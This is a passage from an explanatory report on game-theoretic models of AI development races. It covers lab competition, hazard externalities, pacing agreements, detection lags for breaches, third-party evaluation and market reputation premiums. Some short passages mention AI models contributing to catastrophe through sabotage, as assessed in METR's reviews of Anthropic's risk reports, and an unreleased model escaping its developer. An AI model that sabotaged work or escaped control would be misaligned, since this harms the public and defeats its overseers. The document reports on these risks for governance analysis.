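or full safety if μ is at least *en*. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises.

The results change when teams learn more. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risk the weaker it is. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore gives up only if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, and the leader sets its safety at that level. With a lead of 0.2 and maximum enmity, the leader's system has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. For two teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these average probabilities of disaster:

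| What the teams know | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only their own | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Everyone's | 0.67 | 0.42 |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Once teams know their own, publishing everyone's capability leaves the risk no higher at *e* = 1 and lowers it at *e* = 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues find that publication is worse than private knowledge when enmity is at its maximum and capability matters more than it does here.

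In this model, a rule requiring full safety would lower every team's score by the same amount, so the most capable team would still win, and there would be no disasters. Two teams with maximum enmity and no information would each have an expected payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.25. They meet the participation condition but fail the compliance condition, because a team that cuts safety slightly below full, by ε, gains ε and loses only ε/2.

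If capabilities are public and enmity is at its maximum, the weaker team's payoff is 0 with or without the rule. It would lose a safe race, and it regards its rival's success as no better than a disaster. Developers may therefore find it easier to agree on rules before they know who is ahead.

### Luck, secrecy and close races

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its decisiveness parameter, *m*, sets how strongly a small lead affects the odds of winning. At *m* = 0 the winner is random, so no team has a reason to cut safety, while at very high *m* the results match the earlier model. In an example with high enmity, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, public information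 mostly helps, because teams that discover a wide gap compete less hard.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The United States could not check the claim, believed it was far behind, and built long-range missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. In the space race, by contrast, public information sped up the competition. The launch of Sputnik showed the United States that a close rival was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up a programme it had treated as a low priority. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to fit their model, so the cases show that its mechanisms are plausible but do not test it.

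A race can be more dangerous when one rival is somewhat behind than when the two are level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models rivals who can wait until they understand a technology better before deploying it. Two bitter rivals at the same level may both wait, since each has a fair chance of winning later with a safer system. A rival that is somewhat behind has less chance of winning by waiting and may risk deploying the system it already has, while one that is very far behind gives up.

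All these models treat a race as a single contest. If developers deal with each other repeatedly, information also helps them discover breaches, which they couldn't otherwise punish.

### The danger a developer ignores

In the basic version of Armstrong's model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered a race in which the loser's carelessness adds to the risk. With two teams, maximum enmity, no information and no luck involved, safety is 0.5 when overall safety depends on the winner alone. When it depends equally on both teams, each chooses 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Safety falls because cutting corners gives a team the same competitive benefit as before but reduces the safety of the system it hopes to win with by only half as much.

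The hazard externality is the danger that a developer's speed creates for others, and that the developer therefore ignores. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares its effect with that of the prize for being first. The paper models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

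Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. It uses a fixed 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs.

Hazard here means the monthly rate of catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet. It adds up over time, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a total of 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Going slower lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, which reduces the hazard, but the lab also spends more months at each level, which increases the total. Gan calls the net reduction in the total from one more month of delay the value of a month.

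If one rule sets the same speed for all the labs, a month's delay leaves their relative positions unchanged. It costs them only the value lost when profits arrive later, which Gan sets at *r* = 0.25% a month. The labs therefore benefit jointly from slowing down further as long as another month of delay reduces the total hazard by more than 0.25 percentage points.

A lab that chooses alone faces a different calculation:

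1. With *N* labs, its own research causes 1/*N* of the hazard, so slowing down reduces the total by only 1/*N* as much as if all of them slowed.
2. It loses *r* because its profits arrive later.
3. It also loses ground in the contest. The prize for commercial leadership makes up a share π of the industry's value, and a number κ sets how much each month of head start improves the odds of winning it. A month's delay costs the lab κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*.

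The lab slows down only if its part of the saving exceeds both losses. Multiplying through by *N* gives the condition that the value of a month must exceed

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this threshold is about 8.3%, 33 times the threshold under a common rule. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of it, the hazard externality for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5.

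Suppose a month's delay by every lab would reduce the total hazard by 5 percentage points. Together the labs would gain 5 and give up 0.25. A lab deciding alone would gain a third of the 5, or about 1.7, and give up 2.75, so it doesn't delay.

### What the common rule achieves

Gan calculated where the labs would end up under different arrangements:

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
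|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They race, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Every lab would be better off under the common rule. Each would still have a one-in-three chance of the prize, but Gan's payoff formula implies that each lab's expected payoff would be about 3.3 times what it is in the race. Even the version of the rule with a 12-month limit would roughly double that payoff compared with the race.

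But each lab would want to cheat. By arriving a month earlier than the rule allows, a lab would gain 2.75% of its expected value and lose less than 0.1% to the added danger. A penalty of about 2.7% of its expected value for each month gained would remove the incentive, if the lab were certain to face it.

The contest looks like the main cause of the danger, but its share depends on whether one removes it before or after the other cause, which is that labs don't count all the hazard they add. Removing the contest first, by making the prize independent of speed, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If the labs already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest lowers the chance only from 33% to 6%, or 39% of that reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%.

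The two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every benefit of speed, including the benefit of winning, three times as much weight relative to the danger. In this model, a liability law that made each lab pay for all the danger it added would leave the risk at 33%, and an agreement to split the prize equally would leave it at 12%.

These figures describe a scenario and are not predictions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the three companies from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose the value of κ that makes labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs race this fast, but not whether they do.

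If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls from 65% to 44%, and the common rule lowers the risk from 25% to 4%. If that chance is below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because discounting and the hazard externality would be enough to push labs past 50%. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but argues that the figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

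The benefit of slowing down also depends entirely on what safety researchers learn in the extra time. If they learned nothing, delay would only prolong the exposure to risk, so the labs would not choose it and a common rule would not require it. The 69-month result depends on the demanding assumption that computing power keeps doubling every six months while almost none of it goes into capability research. By the end, each lab would have nearly 2,900 times as much computing power as at the start.

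Gan also leaves out foreign competitors here. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), estimates that a foreign rival that kept racing would overtake labs bound by the 0.06% limit after about 13.6 months. The version with a 12-month limit on delay is probably closer to what developers would accept, but it removes much less of the danger.

### Restraint by one lab, and shared research

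If one lab alone slows to the speed of the common rule, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Gan's formulas also imply that the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize would drop from 33% to about 1%. Its expected value would fall by about a fifth, while each rival's would more than double, because the rivals benefit from the added safety and face one fewer competitor. A lab that cares about its own returns would therefore prefer that another lab slow down.

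*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result. According to an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, rivals should respond to one company's credible commitment to slow down by slowing down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, when one of *N* labs slows slightly, its rivals also slow if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value a lab keeps without winning, and they speed up if it is worth less. The threshold is 3 times that value with three labs and 8 times with four. A company considering slowing down first would therefore need to know the number of labs and the relative value of the prize to predict how its rivals would respond.

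In Gan's model, one other arrangement slows labs to the speed of the common rule. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so there would be no race. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so a lab that sped up would bring forward the shared danger and the shared profits in the same proportion, and would weigh the two as the whole industry would.

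This is consistent with the finding that public information can make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how strong their rivals are but can't use their methods, so the gap remains and a close second can still gain by taking fewer safety precautions. The labs Gan describes give their methods away, which closes the gap.

In practice, publication would fall well short of this. Labs publish findings after a delay and keep some private, and foreign competitors can read whatever appears. An agreement to publish also needs enforcement as much as an agreement to go slowly does, because a lab that held back one important result would regain a head start.

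### The number of competitors

In Gan's model, adding labs raises the threshold because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to take the prize from. The threshold is 5.0% with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. Two labs use 11% of their computing power for capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 53%. Three labs use 50%, which brings the risk to 75%, and four use the maximum of 95%, which brings it to 81%.

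These figures assume that the total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of labs. If each lab adds its own danger, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, which covered up to five labs.

In Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and they too find that a larger share goes into speed as the number of firms grows. They also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for each, much like the players in Tan's "suicide region". Firms in this position would have a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

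Adding competitors does not increase the danger in every model. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) studies players whose unsafe activity threatens everyone if it passes an unknown limit. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and additional ones make the players less reckless. In Armstrong's model, adding teams can reduce the risk if capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five is seldom weak.

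The models' results are more consistent for adding a second developer than for adding more after that. For a single lab, Gan's threshold is *r*, the same as under a common rule. A merger of all the labs would therefore produce the same restraint as the rule, but it would also create a monopoly, which might harm users more than a limit on speed alone.

### Changing the price of computing power

A government could also try to slow the race by making computing power more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found that this improves safety only under a particular condition. In their model a developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. Performance grows with the power β of the amount spent on it, and safety grows with the power α. Each increase in performance also makes the system harder to keep safe, to a degree θ. When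 developers are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely if, and only if,

θ > α/β.

If α = β = 0.5, the critical value of θ is 1. When θ is 1.5, doubling both kinds of spending lowers a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by about 16%, so more computing power is harmful and a higher price helps. When θ is 0.5, the same doubling raises those odds by about 19%, and a higher price does harm. Nobody has measured θ for the most advanced systems, and its value may change as they improve.

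Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. In a market with few firms, extra resources may go into safety as well as speed.

Jensen and colleagues also considered subsidies for a single developer. A very large subsidy can make a disaster as unlikely as the government wishes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small one can make things worse, since the developer may use it to compete harder. Subsidising a developer that considers safety harder to achieve than its rivals do typically helps if the difference is large, but often reduces safety if it is modest.

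A subsidy large enough to work also determines which developer wins, so the others would lose their chance at the prize. Unless they received a share of it or valued their own survival highly enough, they would not meet the participation condition.

### When better safety methods speed up the race

Better safety methods seem to help everyone even without an agreement, but competition can cancel part of the benefit. Gan calculated what would happen if safety researchers learned 25% faster. If labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But the value of a month at that speed would also fall slightly below the 8.3% threshold, so labs would raise the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe would end up at 66%. About a quarter of the improvement would be lost, and the loss reaches about a third with larger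 improvements.

Requiring more safety work has a similar result. If every lab had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing labs would put the remaining 75% into capability research, and the risk would be 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4%. Gan applies this reasoning to the White House Accord, which includes safety audits but sets no limit on speed, and concludes that the Accord would not slow the race. The audits could still be worth having, since a 54% risk is much lower than a 75% risk.

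*Safety Not Guaranteed* models how competitors can respond to a safety improvement by taking so much extra risk that disaster becomes more likely. Two states choose when to deploy a technology and how powerful a version to use, and they understand the most powerful version least. In an example with fairly low enmity, both avoid that version if using it carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. Between about 17% and 20% they use it only when they are level with each other, and below 17% they use it at every stage of the race. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Further improvements would reduce it, because the states would already be using the most powerful version and could not respond by taking a bigger gamble.

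Gan's labs adjust their speed gradually and keep most of the benefit, but these states switch between a few distinct options, so a sudden reversal is possible. Developers deciding whether to release a model at all may be more like the states. A release condition that stayed in force after safety methods improved would prevent the reversal, as long as developers complied.

Greater enmity between developers raises the overall risk but also makes safety research less likely to backfire. Bitter rivals are willing to deploy dangerous AI systems anyway, so making those systems safer changes the developers' behaviour less.

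## Repeated dealings, detection and the threat of renewed racing

Most of the models so far treat a race as a single contest, so a developer that breaks an agreement never faces a response from its rivals. Real developers build one AI system after another, and each can change its pace when it sees what the others are doing. A developer may therefore keep to an agreement because breaking it would lead its rivals to stop holding back.

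### How future punishment sustains restraint

Suppose two developers play the original prisoner's dilemma round after round. Each gets 8 per round if both comply, 5 if both defect, and 10 for defecting against a rival that complies. Both follow the grim trigger strategy, complying until either one defects and then defecting in every later round. Compared with complying, a developer that defects gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in every later one.

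Let δ be the value today of one unit received next round. Complying forever is worth 8/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth 10 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

8 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + 5δ,

which means δ must be at least 0.4. The agreement then needs no fine and no regulator, because the rival's response takes the place of the penalty.

According to the folk theorem, players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation in a repeated game with no known end. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are.

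The punishment doesn't have to last forever. At δ = 0.9, a single round of mutual defection lowers a defector's payoff by 2.7, which outweighs the 2 it gains by defecting. A short punishment is also safer when monitoring is unreliable. If false alarms occurred in one round out of 20, a grim trigger would end the agreement after 20 rounds on average, even if nobody had cheated.

The agreement can fail if both developers know which round is the last, or if breaches are detected too slowly. In a known last round, neither developer has anything to lose by defecting. Knowing this, they have no reason to comply in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If a breach stays hidden for *k* rounds, the defector collects 10 in each of them, and complying is better only if δ^*k* is at least 0.4. The agreement therefore holds with a detection delay of up to eight rounds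 at δ = 0.9, but only up to two at δ = 0.7.

### A race that somebody wins

Competition between developers may also end because one of them wins. Abraham and colleagues call AGI a one-time event, after which nobody can punish an earlier breach. They extended RAND's model to include such an event. In each round, two countries choose a baseline or an accelerated pace. With probability *p*, nobody builds AGI and the race continues. Otherwise one country builds it, both receive the payoffs of the single-round model, and the game ends.

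While the race continues, the countries earn interim returns from less advanced AI. Each gets *C* if both keep to the baseline pace and *D* if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone gets *F*. Let *S* be the reward for speed and *c* the shared cost of acceleration, as before. A grim trigger then sustains restraint if

*c* + (*C* − *D*)*p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)*S* + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is what a country loses by setting off a permanent race, and the right side is what it gains from a one-round head start.

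Suppose first that there are no interim returns, so the condition becomes *c* > (1 − *p*)*S*. With *S* = 16 and *c* = 10, the single-round game was a prisoner's dilemma in which no agreement could hold without a penalty. In the repeated game, an agreement can hold as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below 62.5%. This is because a one-round head start helps only if AGI arrives in that round, but the race that follows makes AGI more dangerous whenever it arrives.

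Interim returns can strengthen or weaken this result. If *C* = 3, *D* = 1 and *F* = 5, so that racing wastes money, restraint can hold whenever the chance that the race continues is above about 39%. If *D* is 4 instead, so that both countries earn more while racing, restraint can hold only when that chance is between about 46% and 88%. Above that range, AGI is so far off that the extra income outweighs the added danger. Above about 91%, both countries would rather have no agreement, so the agreement also fails the participation condition.

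Abraham and colleagues do not quantify these returns. Racing gives AI companies better products sooner but makes them spend more on computing power, so *C* could be larger or smaller than *D*.

The model probably makes cooperation look easier than it is because it keeps *p* constant. The report acknowledges that AGI may instead become more likely each year as knowledge accumulates. If both countries knew when the chance of AGI would pass the critical level, the agreement could unravel backwards from that date, as it does from a known last round. Acceleration may also bring AGI closer, leaving less time for punishment.

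### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh study a race with no finish line. Each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment and immediately sees the other's choice. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant rate *g*. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits occurs at hazard rate λ, which is constant in the simplest case.

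Racing means developing at speed 1. Pacing means that both firms advance at speed *g*, exactly along the threshold. Take α = 2 and β = 1 in the profit formula given earlier, a threshold speed of *g* = 0.5, and a discount rate of *r* = 3. The profits of two level firms grow at a rate of 1 if they race and 0.5 if they pace. If both start at the threshold, then per unit of current profit

- pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4
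- racing forever is worth 1/(3 + λ − 1) = 1/(2 + λ).

Racing brings faster growth but also exposes the firms to the hazard. Both prefer pacing if λ is above 0.5. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

| Hazard above the threshold | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not universal racing |

The general cutoffs are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. A unit of time is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability, so the numbers do not translate into months or years.

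When the danger is very low, restraint cannot hold because no threat can deter a firm from racing. With a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 0.435 and pacing 0.4. A firm that starts at the threshold and races can secure at least 0.435 whatever its rival does. The rival can never get ahead, so the firm earns at least as much as in a joint race and faces the same danger. Pacing also fails the participation condition, since both firms prefer the race. The public might still prefer pacing, because the model counts a disaster only as lost profit.

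With a hazard of 0.9, each firm's value is 0.4 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both prefer pacing. But a firm cannot get the better outcome by slowing down alone. If it keeps to the threshold's speed while its rival races, the rival's system still creates the same hazard, and the slower firm's profits stop growing. The slower firm's value falls from 0.345 to 0.256, while its rival's rises to 0.417.

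A firm with a small lead has more influence, because its own system sets the level of danger. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, equivalent to a hazard of 0.9, in which the leader is at the threshold and 0.1 units of capability ahead. If the leader paces, both firms are safe until the rival catches up 0.2 time units later, and then they race. This slowdown is worth 0.3396 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing immediately, because the safe interval does not make up for the lost lead.

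At a hazard of 1.2 the comparison reverses, with the slowdown worth 0.322 and racing 0.3125, which is why universal racing is no longer an equilibrium when the hazard is above 1. When it is between 0.5 and 1, slowing down is better than racing only if the rival also slows down.

A grim trigger can provide that assurance. Both firms pace, and if either breaks the agreement, both race from then on. Since each sees the other's speed immediately, a defector gets no head start and exchanges the value of pacing for the value of racing. The compliance condition is therefore the same as the participation condition. Fudenberg and Koh prove this for a wide range of profit functions, provided the hazard stays below the upper cutoff.

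Firms can also wait too long to make an agreement. If their capabilities are already above the threshold, they have to pause until safety catches up, and they remain exposed to the hazard during the pause. With a hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would rather race than pause for more than about 0.12 time units. With a hazard of 1.2, they would accept a pause of up to about 0.19 time units.

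Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4, because firms that pace give up less growth. In Gan's model, by contrast, labs had no agreement to protect, so they responded to better safety methods by speeding up, which cancelled part of the benefit.

### How long a breach can stay hidden

A firm has more to gain from cheating if it can get ahead unseen. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals learn about a model only when its developer deploys it, a fixed time *L* (the detection lag) after building it. A firm that breaks a pacing agreement can therefore race for *L* before its rival responds, which gives it a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. Both firms then race at the same speed, so the defector keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

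With the values used above, breaking the agreement is worth

*B*(*L*) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − [1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)]*e*^(−(1.5 + λ)*L*).

With no lag, *B*(*L*) equals the value of a joint race. As the lag grows, it approaches 1/(1.5 + λ), the value of racing against a rival that never finds out. Pacing is worth 0.4, so the longest tolerable lag satisfies *B*(*L*) = 0.4.

With a hazard of 0.9, the equation is 0.4167 − 0.0718*e*^(−2.4*L*) = 0.4, which gives a lag of about 0.61 time units. With a hazard of 0.6, it is 0.4762 − 0.0916*e*^(−2.1*L*) = 0.4, which gives about 0.09. The same calculation for other hazards gives:

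| Hazard | Value of a joint race | Longest tolerable lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | Any |

At a hazard of 0.6, the firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing, so even a small head start is worth more than the agreement. Raising the hazard to 0.9 makes the tolerable detection lag about seven times as long. At a hazard of 1 or more, even a race that the rival never discovered would be worth no more than pacing.

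Monitoring therefore has to be fastest when the danger is only moderately above the level at which restraint becomes worthwhile. Each firm's compliance depends on its own estimate of the danger, so inspections quick enough to deter a firm that puts the hazard at 0.9 may be much too slow to deter one that puts it at 0.6.

The calculation assumes that a model earns no money and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it, but neither is certain. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which would make its hidden lead grow faster and shorten the tolerable lag. An unreleased model could also cause harm inside the company or escape. That would make cheating riskier for the defector, but it would also endanger everyone else before they could respond.

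### Internal models and what outsiders can see

Developers keep some powerful models to themselves. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for a November Axios report on this, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. The employees' fears suggest that if developers hold back their most capable models because releasing them would be dangerous, rivals who judge progress by public releases will see less of it. A framework that restricts release without providing for checks on internal models could therefore lengthen the detection lag.

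Outsiders can examine some of this hidden progress if a developer gives them access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, by the evaluator METR, is one example. A pacing agreement would need such assessments for every party.

METR's earlier reviews examined Anthropic's own arguments about risk. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided redacted and unredacted drafts of its case that its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. The reviewers said at the time that their practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report for a review of Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) found that the report mostly presented its evidence clearly.

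Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research was harder to check. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey about model use. METR had seen only some of it. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of problems such as the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

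These reviews also came out one to three months after the reports they assessed. The Opus 4.6 report was dated 11 February 2026, and METR published its review on 12 March. Its review of the February report on automated research followed on 8 May. Such delays may be acceptable for assessing a company's argument, but whether they are short enough for a pacing agreement depends on how far a developer could get ahead in that time. A developer that was cheating would also have a strong reason to slow the process down.

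Giving evaluators continuous access to a company, as Amodei has proposed, could shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as an organisation that might do this work and note that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. A firm that can prove it is pacing gives its rival a reason to keep pacing too.

Katzke and Futerman suggest using satellite images of data centres to find secret projects. These images are less useful for checking compliance with a speed limit on AI development, because they can show that a company has a large facility but not whether the company is using it to train a new model or to serve customers.

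For the threat of punishment to work, rivals need to know whether a company has breached the framework, but not how it achieved its results. An evaluator could meet that need by reporting only whether the company complied, while keeping its research confidential, as long as rivals trusted the evaluator and the company could not suppress an unfavourable verdict.

### Keeping the threat credible

Detection deters a breach only if the other party can still respond. A developer that has fallen far behind cannot threaten to resume racing, so the leader has little reason to keep its promises.

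*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain that preserves the threat of renewed racing. A country that is behind agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares some of its other discoveries. The bargain is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also help explain this.

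Paying the laggard in cash works less well than sharing technology. If the leader promises regular payments, it can stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared technology avoids both problems because it keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks its word.

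This limits the earlier finding that a side payment can make a framework benefit everyone. Cash can work between companies whose contracts a court will enforce, but governments have no such court. Technology sharing also has limits. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being first are high, the two sides can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small, partly because a laggard too far behind cannot force the leader to make a deal. The bargain can still work under some conditions even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

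### When information helps and when it harms

The case for fast detection is compatible with the earlier result that public information can make a race more dangerous, which Emery-Xu and colleagues found in contests where a small lead almost guarantees victory. The information in their model is about capabilities, and each side uses it only once, to decide how much safety to give up. A team that discovers a close rival takes more risk, and the rival has no later round in which to respond. Under a pacing agreement, developers learn about each other's conduct and can respond to a breach. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise note that information plays a different role where agreements are possible, because states can make their own behaviour depend on what others do.

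South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and built five more by 1990. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this secrecy helped to prevent a race, since rivals did not know how far behind they were. But a country that had promised not to build such weapons could have used the same secrecy to break its promise without being punished.

A developer sometimes cannot reveal its conduct without also revealing its capabilities. Firms that keep to a pacing agreement stay level with each other, and inspections would show them that they are level. If the agreement then collapsed, they would all know that the race was close, and close races are the most dangerous kind when small leads are decisive. Better monitoring could therefore make a race less likely but more dangerous if it happened.

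This risk may grow as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed enough that the United States could forecast how long the work would take, and it greatly increased its spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is safer early in a race and secrecy is safer near the end. A verdict on compliance that does not disclose developers' exact capabilities would be most useful then.

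Even information about the parties' conduct can do harm if they distrust each other. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and models two firms that can each stop developing for good. Each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay.

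If each firm is sure that the other is rational, faster detection helps. In one example, racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than 15 time units, while with a shorter delay both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. The result is less simple if each firm suspects that its rival would never stop under any circumstances. Suppose, in the same example, that each puts the chance that its rival is rational at only about 8%:

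| Average delay in time units | What rational firms can do |
|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 | Stop together immediately, or race forever |
| About 0.56 to 2.3 | Only race forever |
| Less than about 0.56 | One can stop first and the other follow |

When detection is slow, waiting to see whether a rival has really stopped means a long period of danger, so a firm may prefer to stop on the agreed date. Somewhat faster detection shortens that period and makes waiting more attractive, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Very fast detection solves the problem because a firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow almost immediately.

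A modest improvement in monitoring could thus destroy an agreement that depended on both sides stopping at the same time. This danger arises only at an intermediate level of trust, in a model where stopping is permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could start again, the threat of renewed racing might lead them to stop earlier, but it might also prolong the race.

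## Reputation and the market reward for safety

Customers, like rivals, can punish a careless developer. They can stop buying from it, or pay less, once they learn that its systems are unsafe. If they always did, every developer would have a selfish reason to be careful, and a shared safety framework would add little. In the early 1980s economists worked out how strong this reason must be to keep a firm honest. Their conditions hold for some kinds of AI safety but not others.

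### The premium that keeps a firm honest

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) considers goods whose quality buyers cannot judge before they buy. It assumes that no court enforces a seller's promises, that managers care only about money, and that every buyer hears of it and leaves if a firm cheats one of them. Even then, the threat of losing customers may not keep a firm honest. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of a good product, an honest firm earns nothing beyond its costs, so it loses nothing when its customers leave. To keep firms honest, buyers have to pay a premium above that cost, which Klein and Leffler liken to protection money.

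The size of the premium depends on how much a firm saves by cheating and how likely buyers are to notice, as Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, showed. Suppose a yearly licence for an AI system costs a developer 60 to provide with careful safety work and 40 without it. These numbers are invented, and the discount rate is 10% a year. A developer with a reputation for care charges 60 plus a premium *m*. If it skips the safety work for a year, it saves 20. With probability *d*, buyers find out and it loses the premium in every later year, a loss worth *m*/0.1 today. It therefore stays careful if

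20 ≤ *d* × *m*/0.1, or *m* ≥ 2/*d*.

The condition is the same for a developer that would skip the work every year until buyers caught it.

| Chance that buyers find out | Premium needed | Price of a careful licence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 62 |
| 50% | 4 | 64 |
| 10% | 20 | 80 |
| 1% | 200 | 260 |

Buyers will pay only a limited premium. Suppose a careless licence sells for 40 and a careful one is worth 30 more to buyers, so they will pay at most 70 for it. The safety work costs the developer 20, which leaves a premium of at most 10, and at that premium the developer stays careful only if the chance of discovery is at least 20%. Below that, the safety work could still benefit both sides, because it is worth more than it costs, but buyers can't trust the developer to do it because the compliance condition fails.

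Klein and Leffler note that a firm expecting higher sales needs a smaller premium, because it has more future business to lose. If sales in the example grew by 5% a year, the required chance of discovery would fall from 20% to just under 10%. AI companies that expect rapid growth should therefore have a strong reason to protect their reputations.

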